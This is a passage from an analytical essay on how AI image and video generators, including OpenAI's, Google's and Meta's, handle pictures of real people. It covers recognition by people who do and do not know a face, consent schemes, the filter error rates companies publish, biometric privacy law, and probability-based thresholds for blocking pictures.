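The bill has some protections against unjustified removal. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a picture in a notice would face a penalty of at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. A platform with a designated agent and an objectively reasonable belief that a picture is not a replica would owe only actual damages if it was wrong. These provisions help most with obvious cases. If the platform's staff have never seen the person a notice concerns, they would have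 trouble forming a reasonable belief about whether she is readily identifiable, so removing the picture is the safer choice.

Although the sponsors have the better argument about what the bill permits, the critics have the better one about what platforms would do with it. If the definition specified who has to recognise the person, platforms' decisions would match what the bill permits a little more closely, because staff would at least know whose recognition they had to predict.

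### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People are much better at recognising faces they know than faces they don't, and the difference is larger than most people expect. Rob Jenkins, David White and colleagues demonstrated this in *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011). They shuffled together 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each woman, and asked British viewers who knew neither woman to sort the pictures into one pile per person.

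None of the British viewers made the correct number of piles, which was two. The typical British viewer made seven or eight. Nearly all of the Dutch viewers who knew the celebrities made two piles when given the same task.

The British viewers seldom put the two women in the same pile. More often, they mistook one woman for several because her hair, expression, age or the lighting had changed. In software terms, they made many false non-matches and few false matches. Someone who knows a face has seen how it varies, and can discount a new haircut or a bad camera. Knowing how other faces vary does not seem to help much, since the British viewers had presumably learned the faces of people they knew and still made these mistakes.

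Argueta and colleagues' students made the opposite mistake when they picked the wrong man from a line-up. The two findings are compatible, because software had chosen the wrong men for their similarity, whereas the two Dutch celebrities were not chosen that way. Viewers who don't know the people pictured can therefore take photographs of one person for different people, and can also confuse people who look very alike.

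This weakens the idea of having a neutral viewer compare a picture with the person complaining. A juror in a California case, or a moderator comparing a generated picture with a councillor's official portrait, has the same task as the British viewers. If the generator has given the councillor longer hair and evening light, the moderator may well decide that it is somebody else, while the councillor's colleagues would recognise her immediately. Giving the moderator several varied reference photographs would probably help more than asking a second moderator who is just as unfamiliar with the councillor.

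Recognising who is in a picture is a separate skill from noticing that the picture is fake, and familiarity with the person helps much less with noticing fakes. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), psychologists at Swansea University, the University of Lincoln and Ariel University used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E to make realistic faces, including those of film stars, and asked people to tell them from real photographs. Participants could not do so reliably, and knowing the star or having genuine photographs for comparison did not help much.

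A fan who mistakes a generated picture of a star for a photograph has still correctly recognised the star. Together, the two results mean that realism requirements, such as "highly realistic" or "indistinguishable", exclude cartoons but few of the images a photographic generator makes. Most disputes about realistic pictures will be about identity, and their outcome will depend heavily on which viewer is chosen.

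### Which audience should count

Let q be the share of an audience that knows a person's face, and r the share of those people who recognise her in a particular picture. The share of the whole audience that recognises her is

recognition = q × r

Suppose 80% of adults know the film star and 90% of them recognise her in a generated picture. Then 72% of all adults recognise her. Now suppose 1,000 of the country's 50 million adults know the dentist, and 90% of them recognise her in an equally accurate picture. Then 0.0018% of all adults recognise her. The two results differ only because q, the share of adults who know the person, is different.

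A test based on a random sample of the public therefore mostly measures fame. If a company showed the dentist's picture to 1,000 random adults, there would be about a 98% chance that none of them had met her. The company would conclude that she was not identifiable, even though her patients would recognise her.

Judge Motley avoided this in Woody Allen's case by counting only people who could identify a real photograph of him. Her test measures r and leaves out q, so it treats the star and the dentist alike. That makes it the right starting point for a rule about consent, because a private person has as much interest as a film star in refusing to appear in a picture. Sometimes she has more, because the dentist has no publicists to deny that a picture is real and has to explain it to her patients one at a time.

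But if we count the people who know her, an invented face would be identifiable whenever it happened to resemble anyone, because everybody is known to somebody. In a country of 300 million people, face recognition software with a false match rate of one in a million would match the average invented face to about 300 of them. Friends and relatives are probably harder to fool, but even if they were 100 times harder, the average invented face would still have three doubles. If a rule protected all of these doubles from accidental resemblance, a generator could hardly draw a realistic face.

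This is the best argument for an exception like the one the committee added to the NO FAKES Act. Familiar viewers can decide whether a picture looks like a private person, but the rule should also require some evidence that the picture came from her, such as her name in the prompt or her photograph among the uploads. For famous people, a company can be stricter and ignore origin, because there are few of them and a small gallery blocks few invented faces. Requiring evidence of origin for private people would let through an accidental double of the dentist, even in a pornographic scene. She would need a way to have the picture removed after somebody recognised her, whether or not anyone was to blame for making it.

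Self-recognition is a poor substitute for recognition by people who know the person, because people know their own features and history unusually well and may be hoping for money. Don Newcombe and Lindsay Lohan both recognised themselves, but only Newcombe had a source photograph to support his claim. His claim was also more convincing because his family and former teammates had recognised him.

People who don't know the person can matter too. The councillor's fake mugshot would fool only voters who had never seen her. A test that counts only familiar viewers would correctly find no likeness but miss the deception. Because the caption identifies her, the company would need a rule about false claims rather than one about faces.

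A filter can predict fairly well whether people will recognise a public figure, because a gallery of photographs can substitute for the millions of people who know that figure. It has no such substitute for a private person. Suppose a boy uploads a classmate's photograph, asks for a picture of her drunk at a party, and sends the result to the 30 people in their class. A check of the finished picture alone would not identify her, because no gallery contains her and no moderator has seen her, but everyone in the class would recognise her.

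## How image and video generators apply the rule

A company can stop the boy without knowing who his classmate is, because her photograph shows that a real person is involved. OpenAI tried a version of this in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a classifier labeled every uploaded picture as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit pictures of realistic children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic children. About a fifth of the pictures it labeled as realistic children were mislabeled, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

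This protects the classmate because the rule depends on her age, not her name. If the boy uploaded a photograph of the dentist, the classifier would label it a realistic image of an adult, but whether he may edit it depends on her consent, which no classifier can detect from a photograph. For adults, a company has to trust the user's word or work out who is in the picture.

### OpenAI's opt-out list

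OpenAI tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E generators from making any pictures of public figures, but dropped that rule for adults in March 2025. Users could then get a picture of a politician by typing the politician's name. OpenAI used filters to try to block sexual, hateful and some violent images, along with realistic images of public figures under 18. Public figures could opt out, and by July OpenAI had a form for this on its policy page.

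Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why the company didn't ban pictures of public figures. A ban would require someone to decide who is a public figure, and she didn't want OpenAI's staff to judge who was "important enough". An opt-out list would let anyone the generator could depict decide for themselves whether to allow it. OpenAI also wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political pictures.

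Satire is a good reason to prefer an opt-out for politicians, since few of them would agree in advance to be mocked, but it is a poor reason to prefer one for private people. A private person, such as a dentist, would have to learn that the opt-out list exists and then find the equivalent list at every other company. A list of names would also do little to protect her, since users would generate images of her from a photograph.

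The list is also hard to enforce. A company that has only a name can refuse requests containing it, but it would then also refuse requests for anyone else with that name. To recognize a listed person's face in a finished picture, the company would need photographs of that person, and the people on the list are the least willing to let it have them. OpenAI's addendum and policy page don't explain which method it used, and neither of the system cards it published for its 2026 image generators mentions the list.

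OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now set a general rule against using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A realistic picture of a senator taking a bribe would confuse viewers in a way that a watercolour caricature of her would not. Because the rule depends on what viewers might believe, it has much the same limit as the statutes that cover only realistic replicas.

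### Consent in Sora

OpenAI chose the opposite default for living people when it launched the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) promised to block videos of real people unless they had consented through *cameo*, a feature that let users record themselves and choose who could put them in videos. At launch, Sora did not make videos of public figures from text, and OpenAI restricted uploads that showed realistic people.

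OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that people could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that used their character, including other users' drafts. They could also limit major changes to their appearance and keep themselves out of embarrassing scenes. People could therefore check the videos themselves, whereas an output filter has to predict who will recognise a face.

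Living people had to opt in, but the dead could appear unless somebody opted out for them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. issued a joint statement after users made disrespectful videos of him. OpenAI said there were free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that their families should ultimately have control, so estates could ask it to stop. Fortune noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public or historical figure, which is the judgement Jang had hoped to avoid.

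The opt-in rule also failed to stop users from making videos of at least one living star, the actor Bryan Cranston, without his permission. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that OpenAI issued a joint statement on 20 October 2025 with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. The company had strengthened its guardrails against copying voices and likenesses without consent, and it agreed to answer complaints quickly. It is hard to judge how much the change helped without error rates from before and after it.

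An opt-in rule is much harder for a filter to enforce than an opt-out rule, which only requires it to recognise the people on a list. Under an opt-in rule, the filter has to recognise everyone who isn't on the list, or at least tell real people from invented ones. Cranston should have been among the easiest people to protect, since he is famous and widely photographed. The dentist, who is neither famous nor much photographed, depended on OpenAI's control over uploads.

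By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed that control and allowed uploads of other people if the user attested that those people had consented, with stricter limits on what the videos could show. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the Sora website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and the company set 24 September as the last day for developers to use Sora in their own products. The headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that Sora may return.

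### What the published error rates measure

OpenAI publishes more test results than most people would expect, but they do not reveal how often it correctly identifies a real person. These are the closest figures:

| System and test | Harmful content that got through | Harmless requests or content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 generator, prompts from expert testers | 2.9% of tests | 14.4% |
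| March 2025 generator, prompts like those of ordinary users | 6.8% of tests | 0.7% |
| Sora 2, sexual content using someone's likeness | 1.6% of violating videos | 2.4% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, instant mode | 3.9% of violating images | Not reported |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, thinking mode | 12.5% of violating images | Not reported |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, mixed "other" category | 1.5% to 1.6% of prompts | Not reported |

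Of the figures here, only Sora's deal specifically with likeness, and they are for a filter that targets nudity and sexual content. Such a filter could block every sexual video of Cranston and still allow a non-sexual one that he never agreed to.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how much the separate checks contribute, based on prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds. In instant mode, 685 of 3,112 generated images broke the company's rules. The image check would have caught 87.3% of these and the request check 77.2%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, about nine percentage points more than the image check alone, and missed 27 images.

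In thinking mode, where the system reasons before it draws, the two checks together caught only 87.5% of the images that broke the rules. Even so, slightly fewer of all images broke the rules and escaped both checks, 0.8% compared with 0.9% without thinking. The reasoning model had already turned many of the bad requests into harmless pictures, and the violations that remained may have been harder to spot. None of these figures separates pictures of real people from gore or extremism.

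For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI did break the results down by topic, but it grouped "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and other miscellaneous content. In that category, 1.64% of the adversarial prompts got a forbidden picture past the safeguards on one version of the model and 1.53% on the other, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. The differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI also described a check that considers an uploaded photograph together with the request, which makes sense because a portrait of the dentist and a request for a prison cell are each harmless alone.

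Those percentages understate how often the system fails, because about three quarters of the prompts produced a safe picture anyway. Among the rest, the system let about 6% to 7% through. The rate for real people could be much better or worse than this overall figure.

The missing figures for harmless pictures also matter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) puts the company's output at more than 3 billion images a week. If nearly all of them were harmless and the filters wrongly blocked 0.7%, as in the March 2025 test of ordinary requests, users would lose about 21 million images a week. These figures don't show how many of those images would be blocked because of a resemblance like the teacher's to the film star.

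### Google's rules for identifiable people

Google's written rules are narrower than OpenAI's. Its December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids intimate images without consent, impersonating someone to deceive, and using personal data or biometrics without any consent the law requires, but it does not forbid pictures of real people in general.

Some of Google's products have been stricter. When its Gemini assistant resumed making pictures of people in August 2024, after a six-month pause, Google said the assistant would not support photorealistic, identifiable individuals. A year later, Google released an editing model that it promoted for keeping people in uploaded photographs looking like themselves. The restriction can't have applied to those edits in the same way, since they were meant to show identifiable individuals.

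Google documented a separate celebrity filter for Imagen, a generator it offered to software developers. Developers could let Imagen draw adults or forbid people altogether, but no setting allowed celebrities. The filter could reject a request or a finished picture, with a different error code for each. Google did not explain how the filter recognised a celebrity in a picture, or how famous somebody had to be to count as one.

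### Muse Image and the named account

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator for its Meta AI assistant and its apps. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Muse Image Explained* describes how users could tag a public Instagram account in a request, which let Meta AI draw on that account's public photographs. To request an image of someone with a public account, a user needed only that person's username.

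The company could tell whom such a picture was of without comparing faces, because the user had named the account and the account supplied the photographs. Intention and causal origin therefore both identified the account's owner. Even if the face came out badly and scored 0.2 against her portrait, the picture would still be of the dentist. The account is less reliable evidence when its photographs show several people. Meta limited the feature to adults' accounts, but a mother's public account may contain more pictures of her daughter than of herself.

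Meta therefore had information that other companies struggle to get, and it could have asked the dentist for permission or told her about the picture, but it did neither. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Meta included account owners unless they opted out and did not notify them when a user made a picture of them.

The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA said nobody should use a person's likeness without clear, documented consent, and SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out. Meta answered that it had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, but the critics objected to Meta making any images of people without asking them.

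Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after the launch. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to let people control whether others could use their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". An opt-out gives some control to people who know about it, but it was much harder to defend here than in OpenAI's case for satire, because it covered private people who had posted holiday pictures and had no reason to expect that strangers would generate new ones of them.

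Muse Image itself remained available. Users can still combine uploaded photographs, and the system can search the web for visual references, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026). The system also reviews and corrects its own drafts. Meta presents this as a way to improve pictures and doesn't mention comparing the faces in them with those of real people.

### Which companies disclose face matching

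None of the documents discussed here from the three companies describes a step that compares generated faces with a reference gallery. Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, do say they use face matching, but on material that people post or run as ads.

| System | Rule for real people | Disclosed face matching |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 | Consent needed where a likeness could confuse authenticity | None |
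| Sora 2 (app closed April 2026) | Opt-in for the living, opt-out for the dead | None |
| Google's Imagen | No celebrities | None; a celebrity filter on outputs, method not stated |
| Meta's Muse Image | No violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people | None |
| Meta's scam detection | No fraudulent use of public figures | Yes, on suspected scams |
| YouTube's likeness detection | Enrolled people can ask for removal | Yes, on uploaded videos |

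A company might match faces without announcing it, and OpenAI's monitor, which interprets both pictures and text, might recognise some famous people without a gallery. The documents don't establish either. A filter may have rejected the teacher's spacesuit picture because of a word in her request, so the rejection doesn't show that her similarity score was too high.

### The gallery problem

A face-matching filter can protect only people whose faces are in its database. To protect a private person, such as a dentist, it would need photographs of her. Nobody can predict which private people users will target, so protecting everyone this way would require a database of everyone's faces.

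Meta avoids this by comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements only with those of public figures. The software still has to process every face in an advertisement to check whether any belongs to a public figure. Meta says it doesn't try to identify the other people and that it deletes their embeddings after the comparison. It uses similar software to help people back into locked accounts by comparing a video selfie with their profile photographs, which is close to the check that would help the teacher.

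In October 2025 YouTube began opening *likeness detection*, an opt-in tool, to creators in its Partner Program, through which they earn money from their videos. A creator submits an identity document and a short selfie video, and YouTube then looks for that face in newly uploaded videos. The creator can review the matches and ask for a video's removal. Some matches will be genuine clips of the creator, so the decision to remove a video does not depend on the face alone.

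Enrolment solves the consent problem for the people who enrol. It suits someone who makes a living from her face and expects imitations. It helps the classmate much less, because she has no reason to enrol until the boy has already shared the picture. If generators adopted the same system, she would also have to register her face with each company separately, unless they shared one gallery.

A shared gallery of everyone's faces would be more dangerous than the fakes it was meant to stop. Whoever controlled it could name the people in almost any photograph, including one of a protest or a clinic's waiting room. If someone stole a copy, the people in it could not change their faces as they would a password. The gallery would also make a poor filter, since nearly every invented face would match somebody. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for facial recognition databases without the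 consent of the people in them.

Some of these dangers already exist, because social networks hold photographs of billions of people under their names. Computing embeddings from those photographs adds to the dangers by making it easy to search them for an unknown face, which is otherwise hard. Lawmakers in Illinois and Europe have regulated that step in particular.

### The limits in Illinois and Europe

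Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a written release before it captures a scan of their "face geometry". The Act doesn't treat an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier, but courts have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs. The Act has no exception for famous people, so a company could need the film star's written release to turn her portrait into an embedding, even if the portrait has been widely published.

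People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, they can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. Even so, a company that negligently added all of Illinois's about 12.7 million residents to a gallery could in theory owe over $12 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs.

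Bystanders are a harder question. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because its software had processed his face in photographs his friends had posted. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him because the numbers the software computed for non-users could not be used to identify them. By that reasoning, a filter could probably scan the woman on the train, or a stranger behind her, and discard the result. The gallery would still be a problem because it is useful only if its entries can be used to identify people.

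The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws a similar line. A photograph is ordinary personal data, but biometric data that a company processes to identify someone falls into a special category. Processing it is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. Regulators have enforced this against Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search service. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million for building an illegal database, which is roughly what a filter would need to protect everyone.

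These laws have affected how companies set up their galleries. When Meta announced its celebrity scam tests in October 2024, Reuters reported that the company would exclude the EU, Britain, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, where it lacked regulatory clearance. Elsewhere, Meta enrolled affected celebrities automatically and let them opt out. It brought the protection to the EU the following year, but asked public figures there to opt in.

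European legislators could permit a face gallery to block fakes if they thought the public interest was strong enough, and Illinois could amend its Act. Until they do, a company that wants to match faces in either place has to start with people who consent. A film star can do that quickly through an agent, but the classmate may be too young to give consent.

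## Combining the evidence into a decision

Even a company with a lawful gallery has to decide what a high score means. When the woman on the train matches the film star, the score is evidence about whom the picture shows, as are the wording of the request, any uploaded photograph and the rest of the scene. The use of the picture matters separately, because it changes how much harm a mistake does. Forensic scientists have a method for combining a face score with other evidence, and decision theorists have a rule for acting on the result.

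### Adding a face score to the other evidence

For the moment, take "the picture shows the star" in the sense of the origin account, so that her face got into the picture through the request, an upload or the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) states the rule in terms of odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

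The *prior odds* are the chance that the picture shows the star divided by the chance that it doesn't, before anyone has looked at the face. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the score is if the picture shows her than if it doesn't. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 9/10.

All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability |
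|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 1 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| Star named | 9 to 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 to 1 | above 99.9% |
| Nobody named, generator drifts towards the star | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Nobody named, much stronger score | 1 to 100,000 | 950,000 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |

The first two rows could describe the same face with the same score, and only the request differs. How likely a high-scoring picture is to show the star depends partly on how many unrelated pictures there are. Ignoring that number leads to the mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, which here means concluding that a picture is 99.9% likely to show the star because just one unrelated picture in 1,000 would score this high.

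Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink explain in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (2026) that a laboratory has to convert a raw similarity score into a likelihood ratio by scoring many pairs of photographs known to show the same person and many known to show different people. In the invented counts used earlier to explain thresholds, 90 of 1,000 same-person pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.5, as did 3 of 1,000 different-person pairs. A score in that range is therefore 30 times more likely if both photographs show the same person. *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation* reports that the conversion works better when it accounts for image quality or facial features.

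A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is generous by the standards of human experts. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey calculated ratios from trained examiners' answers in several tests (*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, 2026). The highest ratio for any pair of photographs was about 27 in one test, 50 in another and 506 in a third. Some of these tests used deliberately difficult pairs.

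The software's large apparent advantage, in the last row of the table, relies on a false match rate measured on photographs of real strangers. If the software catches 95% of pictures of the star and falsely matches one stranger in a million, a match is nominally 950,000 times more likely when the picture shows her. But the company needs to know how often the generator's pictures of other dark-haired women of thirty would match the star, and thresholds set on real photographs have failed badly on generated faces.

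The prior odds are just as uncertain. They should be higher for a film star than for the dentist, since Alper and colleagues found that generators reproduce famous people's faces better. But nobody has measured how often a star's face appears unprompted. Odds of 1 to 100,000 also can't apply to everyone in a gallery of 100,000 people, because every picture would then show an average of one gallery member.

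### Evidence that overlaps

Other clues multiply the odds in the same way, but only if each adds something new. Suppose the request mentions a white coat and a red umbrella, as in the star's most famous film, and someone who wants a picture of her is 50 times more likely to mention them than someone who doesn't. The odds rise from 1:100 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. The finished picture also contains a white coat and a red umbrella, but this adds almost no evidence because the generator drew them at the user's request. If the company multiplied by 50 again, it would wrongly raise the odds to 25:1, or 96%.

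A Los Angeles prosecutor made this mistake in the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, a couple accused of a robbery in 1964. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail, an interracial couple in a car and a yellow convertible, and got a probability of one in 12 million. The jury convicted them. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches. The prosecutor also had no reliable source for the individual frequencies, and a company that guesses its likelihood ratios has the same problem.

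The request check and the image check on ChatGPT Images 2.0 have a milder overlap in what they miss. In OpenAI's instant-mode test, both checks missed 27 of the 685 forbidden pictures, compared with about 20 expected if they failed independently. In thinking mode, both missed 58, compared with an expected 56. The overlap for pictures of real people could be larger or smaller.

Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that programs which treat dependent clues as independent usually produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They still tend to rank cases in the right order, so a company can correct the probabilities by checking them against known cases.

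The filter could instead give a language model the request, the upload and the picture together and ask for one probability. This accounts for some of the overlap, but the answer also needs checking. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap moderation model on 142,658 online comments. When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, only 49% of human raters, on average, had called it toxic.

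Looking at more context can change a decision in either direction. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) describes a request for advice on Reddit that looked harmless until the user's comment history revealed a bankruptcy. It also describes a series of posts that looked like spam but were legitimate promotion of open-source software. Similarly, a user who has spent an hour asking for scenes from the star's films probably wants her on the train too, unless the last request was for "a fan dressed as" her.

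### When blocking costs less than allowing

The company also needs a probability threshold for blocking a picture. Let p be the probability that a picture shows a real person without permission, c_b the harm from a wrongful block, and c_m the harm from a missed depiction.

1. If the company allows the picture, the expected cost is p × c_m.
2. If it blocks the picture, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_b.
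3. Blocking is cheaper when p × c_m is greater than (1 − p) × c_b.
4. Rearranging, the company should block when p > c_b / (c_b + c_m).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful block, the company should block above 1/6, or about 17%. The ratios below are again invented:

| Picture | Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|
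| Sexual image | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Fake endorsement of an investment | 200 | 0.5% |
| Woman reading on a train | 1 | 50% |
| Political satire | 1/9 | 90% |

Companies already vary their thresholds with the stakes to some extent. In Sora 2, for example, OpenAI applied stricter moderation thresholds to content involving minors.

A cut-off of 0.1% means blocking many pictures that almost certainly show no real person. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, rejects cut-offs below one half for criminal trials, because a judge would then convict people she thought were probably innocent. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, his formula requires a probability of guilt above 91%. But refusing to show a picture is usually more like declining a card payment than convicting somebody. Elkan points out that a bank can reasonably refuse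 a large transaction that is probably legitimate, since the customer loses little and the bank could lose a lot. This comparison fits a user who can replace an invented face better than it fits the teacher, who would keep being refused because of her own face.

A 90% cut-off protects a picture that might or might not show a senator, but political satire usually names its target. When the request includes the senator's name, p is above 99.9%, so the rule would block the picture even if the cut-off were slightly higher. The derivation assumes that a correct identification always justifies a block, but a company that wants to permit satire is willing to let the picture show the senator. It should either set c_m to zero for satirical pictures, which raises the cut-off to 100%, or exempt them before calculating anything.

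### Four pictures

When an unprompted face looks like the star's, the probability is 1% and the cut-off is 50%, so the company should allow the picture of the woman on the train. Even if the prior odds were ten times higher, the probability would be only about 9%, and the company should still allow it. In a sexual picture, the cut-off is 0.1%, so the company should block the same face. Blocking becomes the better choice when a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, so the answer for an advertisement depends on how much damage it could do.

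The harmless picture is harder to judge if "shows" means what the audience account says it means. Most of the star's fans would think the woman was her, whatever the user typed, so p might be 90% instead of 1%. More evidence about the training data would not settle which probability to use, because the two are answers to different questions. The origin account seems better for the picture on the train, since nobody is deceived about anything important, but what viewers believe matters more for an advertisement.

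The likelihood ratio of 1,000 in the first example compared the star with unrelated faces. But the teacher's uploaded portrait scores high against the star, and so will any accurate picture made from it. The spacesuit picture is therefore about as likely to score high if the portrait shows the teacher as if it shows the star, so the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is close to 1.

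The company needs to know whose photograph the user uploaded. Suppose 10,000 users say "this is me" and upload a portrait that matches the star. If 9,900 of them used the star's photograph and 100 are lookalikes who used their own, the teacher's claim is only 1% likely to be true. If a live selfie check passes 95% of the lookalikes and one in 10,000 of the others, it will pass 95 lookalikes and about one impostor. The claim of a user who passes is then 99% likely to be true, so the company should allow the spacesuit if the teacher passes.

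If the teacher asks to appear beside a car in an advertisement, the check proves equally well that she is in the picture, but viewers will still believe they see the star. The company could require a prominent headline like the one Judge Motley would have accepted. Without one, the decision depends on whether the rule covers pictures that mislead people about who is in them.

**The robot on the game-show set.** The robot has no human face to score, so the likelihood ratio has to come from the wig, the gown and the board. As Judge Goodwin argued in Vanna White's case, these features together point to one person. The probability that the picture *evokes* her is close to 100%, and the probability that viewers will believe it *shows* her is close to zero. The decision therefore depends on what the rule covers, which better software can't settle. If the rule covers only depiction, the company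 should allow the robot under any reasonable weighing of wrongful blocking against wrongful approval. If it also covers commercial evocation, the company should probably block the advertisement.

**A private person from an uploaded photograph.** A user uploads the dentist's portrait and asks for a birthday card. The company doesn't need a gallery because it can compare the output with the upload. If the prior odds that the edit keeps her face are 9 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, the picture is almost certainly of her.

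The company doesn't know whether the dentist consented. If one in five people who upload another adult's portrait lacks permission, p is 20%, and the company should allow the birthday card. It should clearly block a sexual edit. For a picture of her drunk at a party, 20% is the break-even point if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block. Most people who imagine being the dentist would say a miss is worse than that, and fewer people consent to humiliating pictures than to birthday cards, so the company should block the party picture too. The classmate's case is easier because the company can refuse realistic edits of children.

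### What a company can do besides blocking

When the user wants an invented face, the system can draw another one instead of blocking the picture. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that reads the prompt and the picture together and can refine an unsafe picture rather than reject it. The user on the train gets a different dark-haired woman after a few seconds. Because a wrongful intervention does little harm, the company can intervene at a much lower probability that the picture shows a real person.

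Changing the picture early also leaves less for later checks to catch. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, adversarial prompts produced forbidden pictures 22% of the time in instant mode and 6.7% of the time in thinking mode.

The company shouldn't just adjust the face until the score falls. *How Private is Private?* (2026) tested methods of altering faces to stop software recognising them. One method, TIP-IM, hid 97% of faces from ArcFace at a false match rate of one in a thousand, but such alterations leave a face plainly recognisable to people. Generating a new face from a different random starting point is safer than slightly altering the existing one, though neither helps the teacher, who wants an image of her own face.

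Asking the user takes little effort, but the answer may be unreliable, because someone making a fake of the star will also say that the woman is nobody in particular. Questions work better when the user can back up the answer, as the teacher can with a selfie, or when the request is ambiguous, such as one for "Michael Jordan".

The company could also pass doubtful cases to a person. Yadav treats this as a third choice with a fixed loss. In one of his examples, the loss is 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a human review. The expected loss is then lowest if the company allows the item when the probability of a violation is below 10%, sends it to review between 10% and 50%, and removes it above 50%.

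Yadav also found that choosing items for review because people disagree about them is a poor way to reduce costs. A company that still wants people to judge contested satire would need a separate way to find it. A reviewer who has never seen the dentist is unlikely to recognise her, so review helps more with judging jokes and consent than with recognising private people's faces.

A label shows viewers that a picture is artificial. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata (a standard record of how a file was made) and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. Viewers have to check for either one, so a visible caption would do more to stop voters from believing the councillor's fake mugshot. Because a caption reduces the harm when a filter misses a depiction of a real person, it can justify allowing more realistic satire. It does little for the victim of a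 sexual picture, who is humiliated even if everyone knows that the picture is fake.

Appeals reduce the harm from wrongful blocks, but a large service would receive many of them. If OpenAI's filters wrongly blocked 21 million images a week, as estimated earlier, and users appealed one block in 100, the company would receive about 210,000 appeals a week. At two minutes each, reviewing them would be full-time work for 175 people. Automatic checks could handle many of these appeals, particularly for users who have already verified their faces.

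A user's appeal also doesn't help the person in a picture that the filter missed. The dentist would need a way to report a picture without first enrolling the way people did for Sora's characters feature.

### The case for one fixed threshold

A company could avoid most of this weighing by choosing one similarity score, such as 0.5, and blocking every picture above it. The same face would always get the same decision, and an auditor could test the filter without judging the value of a joke. Under the rule that weighs harms, managers could defend almost any decision by changing a weight afterwards. Yadav himself calls the right threshold for moderation a "contested value judgment".

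These are good reasons to fix something in advance, but it shouldn't be a similarity score, because a fixed score doesn't keep the error rate constant. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested thresholds that researchers had reused from earlier work, where they were meant to give a false match rate of 1%. On cropped and aligned faces, the actual rates ranged from 0.79% to 2.04%. On whole images, which share backgrounds and framing, they ranged from 2.32% to 5.36%.

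Searching a large gallery makes the problem worse, but *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes a way to correct for it. The paper took 4,000 people from a collection of about two million, searched for each one with their own entry hidden, and recorded the best match among everyone else. It set the threshold at the score that only one in 1,000 of these searches exceeded.

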